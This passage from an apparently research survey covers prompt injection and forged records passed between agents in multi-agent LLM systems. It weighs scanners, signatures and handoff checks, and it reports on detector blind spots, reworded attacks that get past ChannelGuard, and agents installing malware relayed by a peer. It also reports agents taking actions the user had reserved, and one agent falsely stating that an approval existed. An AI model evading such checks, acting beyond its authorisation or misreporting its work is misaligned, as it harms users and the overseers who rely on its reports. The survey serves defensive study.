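Every unsafe outcome under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it. Requiring exact quotes from the request did not help, because the attacker's line was now part of the text the orchestrator had received.

Chen and colleagues proposed checks for the code to run before signing and applied them to the recorded runs. The checks blocked all the unsafe outcomes that had followed the attack. They also refused many harmless requests, as the last column shows, but that overstates the work lost. Of the 22 harmless requests refused with Qwen3-8B, seven had ended in an unsafe outcome in the original runs, 11 had failed or ended in a refusal, and only four had succeeded. Correct completions fell by 8.3 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.8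 for gpt-oss-20b and not at all for gemma-4-12b.

This test was easy for the checks because they look for particular words, such as those that express an obligation, and Chen and colleagues took part of the word list from the attacks themselves. An attacker who phrased the line differently might get past them.

One of the checks used labels to separate the user's own words from forwarded text, but removing those labels changed none of the decisions, which complicates the case for provenance. The check that mattered looked for obligations in the request that the list did not cover. An attack can make an orchestrator drop a requirement without leaving any untrusted text in the list to label. Multi-CaMeL would prevent this when the extra line arrives through a tool, because the orchestrator's planning model would never read it. It would not help if the manager pasted the line into the request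 along with a customer's email, because CaMeL trusts everything the user supplies.

### What a signature proves

In the attack that happened before signing, the signature protected the attacker's version of the requirement. A valid signature shows who sent a text and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the text is right.

The same limit applies to the claim that signing messages stops a hijacked agent. The agent still has access to a valid key, so its messages pass the check. Ghosh (2026) argues in *PCM* that the sender is the party in doubt, and that a lying agent "signs its own lie". The drop to 2.8% that Paul and Nandy measured with signed messages is therefore good evidence that signing protects against forgery and tampering, but weak evidence that it helps when an attacker has misled the agent itself.

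Ghosh proposes attaching evidence to each claim. If one agent tells another that a person approved a refund, the message includes the approval record from a log the sending agent cannot write to. The receiver's software checks the record and classifies the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report cannot count as proven. In the complaints system, the brief to the email agent could include the record of the manager's approval for that recipient, while an address taken from a complaint would have no such record.

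In a test with 712 false messages, receivers using this scheme accepted 10, whereas receivers using the ordinary Agent2Agent protocol accepted all 712. The 10 accepted messages relied on genuine but outdated records. In each case, software tests had passed, someone had then changed the code so that the tests failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. The scheme flagged another 76 messages as unproven and left the receiver to decide how to handle them. It assumes that the service keeping the log is honest, and a hijacked agent may still ask for anything its approvals allow.

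## Whether a second scan catches what the first missed, and what it costs

The case for scanning every handoff relies on later scans catching some of the attacks that earlier ones missed. Whether they do depends less on the number of scans than on whether the scans miss the same attacks.

Suppose a scanner misses 10% of attacks. If three scans failed independently, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But a scanner with fixed rules gives the same result every time it reads the same text, so three scans still miss 10%. Many scanners fall between these extremes. Suppose a scanner always misses 8 of every 100 attacks, perhaps because their wording is unlike anything in its training data, and misses another 2 by chance. Three scans will almost certainly catch those 2, so the miss rate falls only to about 8%.

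False alarms add up even when the extra scans catch nothing. With a false-alarm rate of 2.3% per message, Paul and Nandy's sanitiser would flag about 30% of harmless 15-message workflows (1 − 0.977¹⁵). A scanner with the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported for auto mode would flag about 6%. Both figures assume that false alarms occur independently.

False alarms sometimes cluster in the same tasks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 injection detectors over harmless tool outputs and counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs. On AgentDojo, where a task had 3.5 outputs on average, one detector flagged 3.5% of outputs and blocked 12.4% of tasks, about what we would expect if false alarms were independent. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the same detector flagged 5.1% of outputs but blocked only 6.8% of tasks, compared with about 11% if false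 alarms were independent. Even when false alarms cluster, a poor detector can still block most tasks. One that flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's outputs blocked 59.8% of its tasks.

### ChannelGuard: one test at six points

Hossain and colleagues built ChannelGuard, which is close to a pure case of using one scanner many times. It scores each sentence's similarity to 20 listed attack phrases, where 1 means identical. It blocks text with a sentence scoring 0.60 or more, cuts text that scores between 0.42 and 0.60 to its first two sentences, and passes the rest.

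The researchers applied this test at six points in a system with a planner, three workers and an agent that combined the workers' answers. They ran it with GPT-5 behind Microsoft's Azure content filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. An attack succeeded if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. The table shows how many of 30 attacked runs the most relevant scan blocked. It leaves out the Claude models because they faced only three of the tool and memory attacks.

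| What the scan read | Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen | Llama |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The user's request | A direct instruction | 21 | 26 | 25 |
| A tool result | A planted instruction | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Stored memory | A blunt instruction | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Stored memory | Harmless text that drifts into an instruction | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Stored memory | Forged labels for the system or another agent | 0 | 30 | 30 |
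| Stored memory | An invented record of the user's consent | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| A worker's answer | A subtask altered after planning | Not run | 23 | 15 |
| A worker's answer | The same directive added to every worker's subtask | Not run | 30 | 11 |
| Any of the six points | A reworded direct instruction | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Direct instructions in the user's request were the most dangerous attack that ChannelGuard could stop. It cut their success rate from 80% to 3% on Qwen and from 77% to 10% on Llama. On GPT-5 the rate fell from 33% to 17%, but with 30 runs that difference could be chance.

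Hossain and colleagues then removed one scan at a time. Without the scan of the user's request, the attack's success rate returned to 73% on Qwen and 77% on Llama. Removing any other scan left it at 3% and 10%. With the request scan gone, the remaining scans together blocked only 3 of 30 attacks on Qwen and 2 on Llama, so for this attack they were a poor substitute for scanning the original request. By the time they ran, the planner had turned the request into subtasks, which probably looked less like the listed phrases.

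The removal test covered only direct instructions, so it doesn't show that the tool and memory scans are unnecessary. The tool scan blocked all 30 attacks on each of the five models, including the two Claude models. But most of those attacks would have failed anyway, since without ChannelGuard only 2 of the 30 succeeded on Qwen and none on the other four models. On GPT-5, Azure's filter or the model itself often stopped an attack in memory before a scan did, which partly explains the low counts in that column.

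The handoff scan of the planner's subtasks blocked few runs. The scans of workers' answers on their way to a verifying model, and of the combined answers, blocked none, because an earlier scan had already applied the same test to those answers sentence by sentence.

Hossain and colleagues also calculated how many attacked runs would get past different combinations of scans. Scanning only the user's request and tool results would miss 32% of them on both open models. Scanning the subtasks and the workers' answers as well lowered that to 19% on Qwen but only to 30% on Llama, and raised the scanning time per run from about 78 milliseconds to more than 270.

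Rewording the attack defeated ChannelGuard at all six points, which use the same scanner. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-5, 60% on Qwen and 57% on Llama, almost the same rates as without ChannelGuard. Scanning only the user's request with a different scanner, a classifier built on a Claude model, cut the success rate to 43% on GPT-5 and to zero on Qwen and Llama.

### Factual errors in a chain of agents

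*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a study of honest mistakes, seems to suggest the opposite. Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents: a researcher that extracted figures from company filings, an analyst that computed changes and ratios, a writer that wrote them up, and a reviewer that checked the text for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar put 346 wrong numbers into the researcher's output, most of them dollar amounts shifted by 15–40%, and counted how many reached the final report.

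| Where the check ran | Errors that survived |
| :- | :- |
| Nowhere | 60.7% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% |
| At every handoff | 16.2% |

The check was ordinary code that compared numbers in the text with known correct values. At a handoff, it marked a wrong number and gave the next agent the correct one. At the end, it could only mark the number because no agent remained to correct it, so the 58.4% does not measure how often the check missed errors. A company could send a marked report back to the writer for correction, but Singh and Pawar did not test this.

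The later checks also found very few errors that the first had missed. The first check, on the researcher's output, flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together flagged 76.9%. If the checks failed independently, about 11% of errors would have escaped all three (the product of their miss rates), but 23% did.

The second check may also have helped by repeating warnings that the analyst had not acted on. After the first check, 70.2% of the wrong numbers were still in the analyst's text, although the code had flagged most of them. After the second, which mostly repeated those warnings, 24.6% were still in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% at the same stage with no checks. Singh and Pawar did not run the chain with only the first check, so they could not measure how much the repetition contributed.

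Little of this carries over directly to planted instructions. Nobody had adapted the errors to get past the check, and the code could compare them with the right answers, whereas the complaints system has no list of correct instructions. The finding about timing is more general. In a separate test, GPT-4o, without access to the correct figures, caught 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the reviewer's, after the other agents had turned the numbers into ratios and prose. That favours scanning text before an agent transforms it, which in the complaints system means scanning at the database.

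### How much a different scanner adds

Singh and Pawar's data also show how often two models miss the same error. They gave the original 346 errors to four language models, none of which had the correct figures. Qwen3.5, the most accurate, missed 45. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 76% of all the errors, so it would have caught about 34 of those 45 if the two models' failures were independent. It caught 20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 15 and Llama 3 70B caught 7. Using a different model therefore helped, but much less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. The remaining errors were probably hard for any model without the source, since a wrong dollar amount can still look plausible.

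Models from the same family overlap even more in their errors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested committees of models that judged text while attackers tried to manipulate their verdicts. In its preliminary experiments, committees drawn from one model family reduced attack success substantially less than mixed ones, because their members made the same mistakes.

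Detectors of planted instructions can differ more sharply than this. Liu set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate and measured the share of attacks it caught on different benchmarks. Prismor caught 72.2% on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench. PIGuard caught 95.1% on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2.1% on AgentDojo. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA, and concludes that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data.

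Combining two of these detectors could cover more kinds of text, but this is an inference, because Liu tested them one at a time. Some attacks would still get past most pairs, because no approach except PIGuard caught more than 39% of the BIPIA attacks containing instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. Briefs and reports between agents also differ in form from emails and tool outputs, so a detector that does well at the database may do badly at a handoff.

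Giving a check different instructions or evidence can help too. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports a small test under attack in which a check requiring a subagent to quote the original record cut failures from 15 of 40 cases to 3. A check given only a warning that the stored records might be unreliable cut them to 1. With 40 cases in each group, the difference between the two checks could easily be due to chance.

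### Delay, tokens and blocked work

The delay an extra scan adds depends mainly on whether it calls a language model. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (2026) measured the delay when agents passed messages through a relay written in ordinary code. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on agents that did household tasks in a simulator. The attacks were in the user's instructions, so the results are weak evidence about protection at handoffs, but the delays help compare types of check.

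| Kind of check | Added delay | Model use | Harmless work stopped |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary code | 0.29–0.53 milliseconds per message for a relay; almost none for fixed rules | None | 3.4% of instructions for the rule-based AgentSpec |
| Similarity to listed phrases | About 5 milliseconds per scan in ChannelGuard | A small text encoder | 0–3% of questions |
| Small classifier | 0.12–0.60 seconds per task | One call to a small model per scan | 0–98% of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the detector |
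| Design that calls a large model | 7.6–22.8 seconds per task | Often several calls | 91% of instructions for RoboSafe |

Delay is a weak reason not to scan handoffs when the scans are run by code or small classifiers. Paul and Nandy's scans and signatures together added 225 milliseconds over 15 messages. The way messages are delivered can add more delay than the check. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, delivery through the relay took a median of 265 milliseconds, compared with 2 milliseconds for a direct send, because the receiving agents looked for messages only every half second.

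Checking work with a large model can use more tokens than the work itself. Besides its similarity scans, ChannelGuard has Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each surviving worker's answer five times. These ratings used 31% of all tokens in the GPT-5 runs and just over 60% in the runs with the small open models. Anthropic's two-stage classifier for auto mode limits the extra computation because its slower stage runs only on flagged actions and can reuse most of the fast stage's processing.

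Blocking an attack early can save money by preventing later model calls. ChannelGuard made runs with direct attacks three to four times faster. There is no such saving on harmless runs, which make up most of a company's traffic.

Blocking harmless work is usually the larger drawback. In the test by Wang and colleagues, RoboSafe let only 7% of attacks past without intervening, but agents using it completed 11% of harmless tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a monitor on agents' output that stopped every leak, but the monitored agents completed only 20% of harmless tasks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested checks before signing and found that they refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests.

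Even checks written entirely in code can stop a lot of good work. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested such checks at handoffs in six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage. The checks compared each message with a contract that specified terms such as permitted discounts and payment limits. They halted 94 runs, but a manual review found that 35 of the halts were false alarms caused by defects in the checks. When Elina counted the false alarms as failed work, the checked system did worse than the unchecked one in four of the six workflows. An earlier version of the paper had counted many false alarms as prevented errors and reported gains in all six. In four workflows, justified early halts cut the cost of model calls by 17–53%.

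A check that ends the whole workflow needs a much lower false-alarm rate to be worth running than one that lets the agent try again. In auto mode, a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task, so Anthropic counts a false alarm as a single retry. The system stops and asks a person after three denials in a row or 20 in total.

### Three policies for the complaints example

Suppose the complaints company already scans text as it enters the system. Its scanner misses 10 of every 100 planted instructions, 8 because it cannot recognise them and 2 by chance. The records agent copies the complaints word for word, the summary agent rewrites them, and the email agent passes on the email tool's confirmation unchanged. The company can then choose among three policies:

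- **Entry only.** It adds no scans at handoffs.
- **Every handoff.** It scans all six briefs and reports.
- **Selective.** It scans a handoff only if an agent has rewritten outside text or if that text has gained authority.

The selective policy would scan the handoffs at points 6, 7 and 8. At point 6, the complaints become part of a brief. At point 7, the summary agent returns rewritten text. At point 8, material from the summary may become an instruction to an agent that can send email. The policy would skip the brief to the records agent because it contains no outside text. It would also skip the records agent's report and the final confirmation because their text has not changed.

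The table counts only the overhead of the handoff scans. It assumes that false alarms are independent, and the last column also assumes that a large model takes 8 seconds per scan.

| Policy | Handoffs scanned | Harmless weeks flagged at a 2.3% rate | At a 0.4% rate | Delay with a large model |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Entry only | 0 | 0% | 0% | None |
| Every handoff | 6 | 13% | 2.4% | 48 seconds |
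| Selective | 3 | 7% | 1.2% | 24 seconds |

A 48-second delay hardly matters for a weekly report, but it would matter in a live conversation with a customer. At the higher false-alarm rate, scanning every handoff would interrupt a harmless report about once every eight weeks, compared with once every 15 weeks under the selective policy.

If the company uses the same scanner and shows it only the text, neither policy with handoff scans helps much. Until the summary agent rewrites the complaint, another scan can catch only the 2 instructions missed by chance, which a second scan at the database could also catch. After that, the scanner might recognise some of the other 8, but ChannelGuard's removal test suggests it could also do worse on rewritten text.

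A different check at point 8 could do much better if it received the manager's request and tested whether the manager named the recipient, because it wouldn't need to recognise the attacker's wording. If it missed one in four unauthorised recipients, about 2 of the 8 instructions the entry scanner could not recognise would get through. The selective policy would gain as much from this check as the policy of scanning every handoff, with half as many scans. The entry-only policy could achieve the same result by making the comparison at the email tool, provided the manager's request is available there.

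Some experimental evidence supports being selective. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that removes suspected instructions from text before the agent continues. Cleaning at every boundary where one of its tests raised suspicion gave about the same protection as a more selective setting, but it interfered with 21 of 36 harmless workflows, compared with 6 under the selective setting. *AgentSentry* decides where to intervene by tracing what influenced the agent, so the result doesn't test a rule based on rewriting and authority.

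Ordinary code could apply most of that rule. It can check whether one text is an exact copy of another and detect when a tool result or report becomes part of a brief. But it cannot reliably recognise a paraphrase, so it would have to assume, as taint tracking does, that the complaints shaped every brief the orchestrator wrote after reading them. In a long workflow where agents rewrite almost everything, the selective policy would therefore require scanning nearly every handoff.

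### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies varied both the second scanner and the form of the text it read. An experiment could do so by passing a large set of planted instructions through an entry scan and keeping only those it missed. It would then scan them again at a handoff under four conditions:

| Second scanner | Text passed verbatim | Text rewritten by an agent |
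| :- | :- | :- |
| The same one | Should catch only attacks missed by chance | Shows whether rewriting exposes or hides an attack |
| A different one | Shows how far the scanners' blind spots differ | Shows the combined effect of a new scanner and new wording |

The main result would be the share of attacks missed by the first scan that the second scan caught. The researchers should count a rewritten attack only if it still makes an unprotected agent cause the intended harm, because some instructions will stop working when an agent summarises them. They should also run matched harmless tasks and let attackers adapt to both scanners.

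The experiment should also test a single entry scan strict enough to block as many harmless tasks as the two scans together. If that scan catches as many attacks as the pair, the second scan isn't worth adding. If a different scanner helps as much on verbatim text as on text an agent has rewritten, the company should run both scanners at the entrance and not scan handoffs. Scanning handoffs would be justified if the second scan caught substantially more attacks after an agent had rewritten the text.

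## Whether the receiving model can do the checking itself

A receiving model already reads every brief and report, so it could check them without an extra scanner. If models reliably recognised bad instructions from other agents, separate scans at handoffs would add little. Early evidence suggested that they did not.

### Requests from a peer agent in 2025

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make 18 models install malware on the computer they were using. The models were current in July 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The request reached them by three routes:

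| Who or what delivered the request | Models that ran the malware at least once |
| :- | :- |
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

On the last route, one agent read a poisoned document and passed the command in it to a second agent that could use a terminal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 all ran the command when it came from another agent, though they had refused it when it came from a document. Llama 4 had also refused it when it came from the user.

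These percentages count models rather than attempts. A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once in up to 18 tries (six prompts with up to three runs each), so all three figures look worse than a typical attack success rate. But the peer route was also more effective when comparing the success rates of the best prompts. The best prompt through a peer succeeded every time, while the best one through a document succeeded 78% of the time.

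It is less clear that the models trusted the sender because it was an agent. The first agent passed on the command without the pressure and manipulation that surrounded it in the document, so the second agent saw fewer reasons for suspicion. The second agent also had minimal standing instructions, and its only job was to carry out what it received. In a smaller test, the handoff helped when the second agent had only a tool for testing network connections. All three models tested used the network address they needed and ignored the attacker's addition, which had worked by the other two routes. The attack succeeded again when the second agent had a more flexible tool.

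Later work suggests that recognising a bad adviser and resisting one are different skills. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that six frontier models followed a malicious adviser's suggestions even though they could judge its intentions accurately when asked directly.

### A forged record and a weaker subagent

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, published in November 2026, tested newer models in two unmodified products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents had to answer 180 questions about invented facts from a store of files. The attack used false records rather than harmful requests, and the researchers left the true record for each question in the store and added a forged one. Each forgery had two signs that it was false. It was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

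The paper calls it a harmful revision when an agent answers correctly without interference from a forgery or another agent, but gives the attacker's wrong answer once the forged record reaches it. The orchestrator either searched the files itself or had to delegate the search. The orchestrator and its cheaper subagent were either Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of harmful revisions out of 180.

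| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Cheaper subagent reads them | Equally strong subagent reads them | Cheaper model works alone |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, an expert's note | 1 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 75 | 0 | 136 |
| Codex, an expert's note | 0 | 44 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Code, a notice of correction | 31 | 128 | Not run | Not run |
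| Codex, a notice of correction | 172 | 180 | Not run | Not run |

Two controls show that delegation alone did not cause the errors. When the store contained no forgery, delegating the search produced no wrong answers in either product. When the subagent was as strong as the orchestrator, errors stayed at zero or one. Delegation also changed the task, because an orchestrator usually asked its subagent to summarise the files, whereas an orchestrator reading them itself had to choose between two answers. But the equally strong subagents also worked from the orchestrator's briefs, so the briefs alone can't explain the errors.

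The paper's title slightly overstates the result. With several forgeries combined, the cheaper model was wrong 136 times on its own, but the whole system was wrong only 75 times, so the orchestrator corrected some of its subagent's mistakes. Delegation mattered most for forgeries that the strong model would have caught. Codex accepted the notice of correction 172 times with no subagent involved.

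In a simulated chain, five strong models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, received a misled agent's report and repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 cases. The models were able to judge the evidence but had not been shown it in the first test.

Models also adopted the false claim more often when it arrived as a subagent's result (102 of 120 cases, or 85%) than when the identical wording arrived as a message from a peer (18 of 39, or 46%). They resisted explicit instructions planted in the files wherever the researchers tried them. Treating a report as data may therefore protect a model from obeying instructions in it while making the model more likely to believe its claims. For example, an orchestrator that believes a subagent's false address for the head of support can send the summary to the wrong person without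 obeying any planted instruction.

### Which subagent the orchestrator believes

An orchestrator with several subagents could compare their answers instead of relying on one. In September 2026, Mao, Qian and colleagues tested this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using 1,890 tasks and 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software. Each task offered four subagents, three that served the user and one that had a risky goal. The orchestrator received labels that could describe each subagent's model, its capability tier or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. In some tasks, the labels were false.

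Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer from 25.9% to 74.6%. The share in which that answer determined what the system did rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. The labels may not fully explain these increases, because the mix of models behind them also changed in the paper's worked examples.

Getting more answers did not reliably improve the orchestrators' decisions. When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky answer, orchestrators still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases, averaged across the 16 systems. When they had to consult all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. A language model made these judgements, and on a sample it agreed reasonably but not perfectly with experts.

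Mao and colleagues then tried two ways of handling the labels, with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. Hiding them improved 20 of 24 measures, although the score for harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two of the three programs. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three, perhaps because it made the risky subagent more credible. As with signed messages, confirming a subagent's identity does not show whether its answer is right.

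Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, found that changing the sender's label on a message the agent had already received barely changed the average rate of policy violations, which went from 22.7% to 22.2%. The two results are compatible if labels mainly influence which subagents an orchestrator consults and assigns work to. In Zhu's test, the message's recommendation mattered far more. Agents broke the policy in 218 of 219 cases where another agent advised acting directly, and in none of the 713 where it advised checking the requirements first.

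### Evidence that recent models resist planted instructions

The strongest evidence for relying on the model comes from tests of single agents. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. Trajectory Labs planted instructions in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times per model. In real use, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as financial fraud or theft of private data.

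| Models | Attack success without the extra checks | With them |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The extra checks were Claude Code's auto mode and the equivalent review in Codex. They had almost nothing to stop with the Claude models, where only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without them, or about two in 2,160 attempts. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

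Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model whose results were not reported. The test shows that newer models resist attacks made for a predecessor, but an attacker who could tune attacks against Opus 5 might do better. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's. OpenAI released a new version of its review shortly before Anthropic published the results. None of the scenarios tested messages between agents.

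OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive attacker, a model trained to find prompt injections by repeatedly trying them on the target and revising them. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the attacker then succeeded less than 4% of the time in an exercise held out of that training. On other held-out sets, some chosen for their difficulty, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. These results and the 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Trajectory Labs' test show how much the rate depends on the attacks and the setting.

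Other results favour recent models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% in a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on MultiAgentDojo without added defences, and in ChannelGuard's tests GPT-5 or its content filter often stopped an attack before a scan could. Cheaper models do worse, which matters because companies often use them as subagents. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models, and its attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average and 41.9% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

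### Why a brief is harder to judge

Most of this resistance is to instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output. Models seem to have learned to resist instructions from those sources more than from others. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) gave ten open-weight models the same malicious instructions in different places. Among the five models trained for agent work, the instructions succeeded 53.3% of the time in a tool's description but only 6.7% in a tool's output. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that text in channels meant for instructions generally influenced a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 more strongly than content in its surroundings. A brief is a channel for instructions, so an orchestrator that copies planted text into one moves it out of the material where the next model would have been most likely to resist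 it.

A model can still refuse a brief that is harmful whoever wrote it, such as a request to install malware. The receiving agent's standing instructions affect how likely it is to refuse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*. Agents complied with disguised harmful requests much less often when told to evaluate the task independently than when told that a planner had validated and approved it.

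Many planted instructions are harmful only because nobody authorised them. An outside address in the email agent's brief can look the same whether it came from the support manager or from a complaint. When it does, even a perfect model that sees only the brief can't tell which source it came from, so it can only be more or less willing to send email in both cases.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested this situation experimentally. Each task had two versions in which the agent saw the same claim that someone had approved an action, such as a payment, but the claim was true in only one of them. When the claim came with authenticated, delegated authority, Claude and Nemotron models chose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often in the false version, and the increase was about the same in the true version. Authentication made the models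 more likely to act but no better at spotting false approvals.

When Zhu told agents to treat other agents' recommendations as evidence without authority, violations fell by 9.4 percentage points, but success on harmless tasks fell by 17.7. Telling the agents to check the policy's requirements before acting reduced both by 8.9 points. This second instruction reduced violations almost as much with about half the loss of success, probably because it gave the agents something specific to look for.

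### Giving the receiver the original request

If the email agent also had the support manager's request, it could check whether the brief asked for something the manager wanted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this kind of check at each privileged action, especially after a handoff. The manager's request would have to arrive by a route that doesn't let the orchestrator edit it, or the orchestrator could pass on a mistaken version. In the complaints example, the agent would also need a trustworthy staff directory, because the manager asked for the summary to go to "the head of support" and gave no address.

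In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to go back to the user's request. They used 600 office tasks with no attacker, and in each one the user reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of payments without issuing them. Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks on average, compared with 11.7% for hierarchies of agents. When a restriction was lost or weakened, it usually happened at the first handoff.

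The researchers compared two remedies. In one, a separate agent turned the user's original request into rules, and the system checked every tool call against them. This reduced unauthorised actions with every combination of models and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. In the other, agents passed the rules down the chain and could tighten but not loosen them. That stopped all unauthorised actions, but completion fell by as much as 36.3 points because agents tightened the rules too far.

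This is good evidence for checking against the original request, but weaker evidence for letting the receiving model do the checking. The separate agent that wrote the rules saw only the request and descriptions of the tools, so nothing in a brief could mislead it. An email agent comparing the request with a brief would have to read the brief, including any text an attacker had written to explain away differences between the two.

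The same study shows that a strong receiver can compensate for a poor brief. When GPT-5.6 Sol both led the hierarchy and did the work, restrictions were often lost as instructions were passed down, yet the agents took a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks. When the much cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work under the same lead, the figure was 24.9%. A careful agent might hesitate over many of the reserved actions, such as making a payment or publishing something, without being told to, but it has less reason to hesitate before sending an email to a plausible address.

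### Testing the same content by every route

Syed and Yasaei's design is a good starting point for settling the question. They used the same malicious text whether it came from the user or from a tool, and in their main comparison they also gave the model the same tools in both cases. But they did not test text sent by another agent, and they tested only open-weight models.

A fuller test would use current models, including the strong ones that lead and the cheaper ones that often do the delegated work. Each model would receive the same content from a user, in a tool's output and from another agent, with separate tests for agents' briefs, reports and peer messages. Keeping the wording fixed would show how much the route matters. The researchers should then let an adaptive attacker optimise the wording for each route, with the same number of tries, because an attack tuned for web pages may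 fail in a brief for reasons unrelated to trust.

The content should include requests that are harmful no matter who makes them and ordinary requests that the user never authorised. Each unauthorised request needs a matching version that the user did authorise, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. The researchers should run these pairs with and without the user's original request in the receiver's context.

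If current models refused openly harmful requests from other agents as reliably as they refuse those in tool output, a company could stop scanning handoffs for them. For unauthorised requests, if giving the receiving model the original request cut its errors to nearly zero, even when the attacker adapted, the company could send that request with each brief and let the model compare the two. If the attacker could still persuade the model to accept unauthorised requests, the comparison would have to happen outside the model.

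## What a check at a single handoff cannot see

Suppose the support manager adds to the request that nobody may send the summary until the manager has approved the draft. The orchestrator then leaves this condition out of its brief and asks the email agent to send the attached summary to the head of support. The address is correct, the wording is ordinary, and the brief contains nothing from an attacker, so a scanner would pass it.

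A checker must see enough of the chain to find the evidence of the problem. Here the evidence is in the manager's request. It can also be in the other steps of a task, if each step looks harmless alone, or in text that only an earlier agent has read.

### When a requirement becomes a remark

A requirement can lose its effect even when it is still mentioned. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this on invented office tasks in which something still blocked the final action, such as a missing security review. A reviewing model read the full record and correctly identified the obstacle. A separate model call produced a handoff note. An executor then chose an action based on the note and the goal, without seeing the full record.

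In one example, the note still mentioned the security review but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

Sun and colleagues varied how the note treated the requirement across 1,296 runs. In the table, a requirement counts as no longer binding if the note weakened it or omitted details needed to apply it.

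| How the note treated the requirement | Requirement no longer binding | Executor chose a forbidden action |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Stated it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left someone further down the chain to settle it | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded it with repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
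| Summarised it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summaries damaged the most notes, but deferring responsibility led to about twice as many forbidden actions. Perhaps a note that leaves approval to someone else gives the executor a reason to go ahead, while a note with missing details does not.

The researchers set up each kind of note deliberately, so these rates measure the notes' effects, not how often agents write them. They also told the executor to treat the note as authoritative and not to let a caveat alone stop it. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in company workflows, suggests that some weakening is common anyway. In a test with ten models, 137 of 146 summaries at the first handoff (93.8%) dropped the manager's expression of uncertainty. In one recorded run, an agent that had noticed a missing approval later said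 in a message that the approval existed.

### A safe action after a damaged handoff

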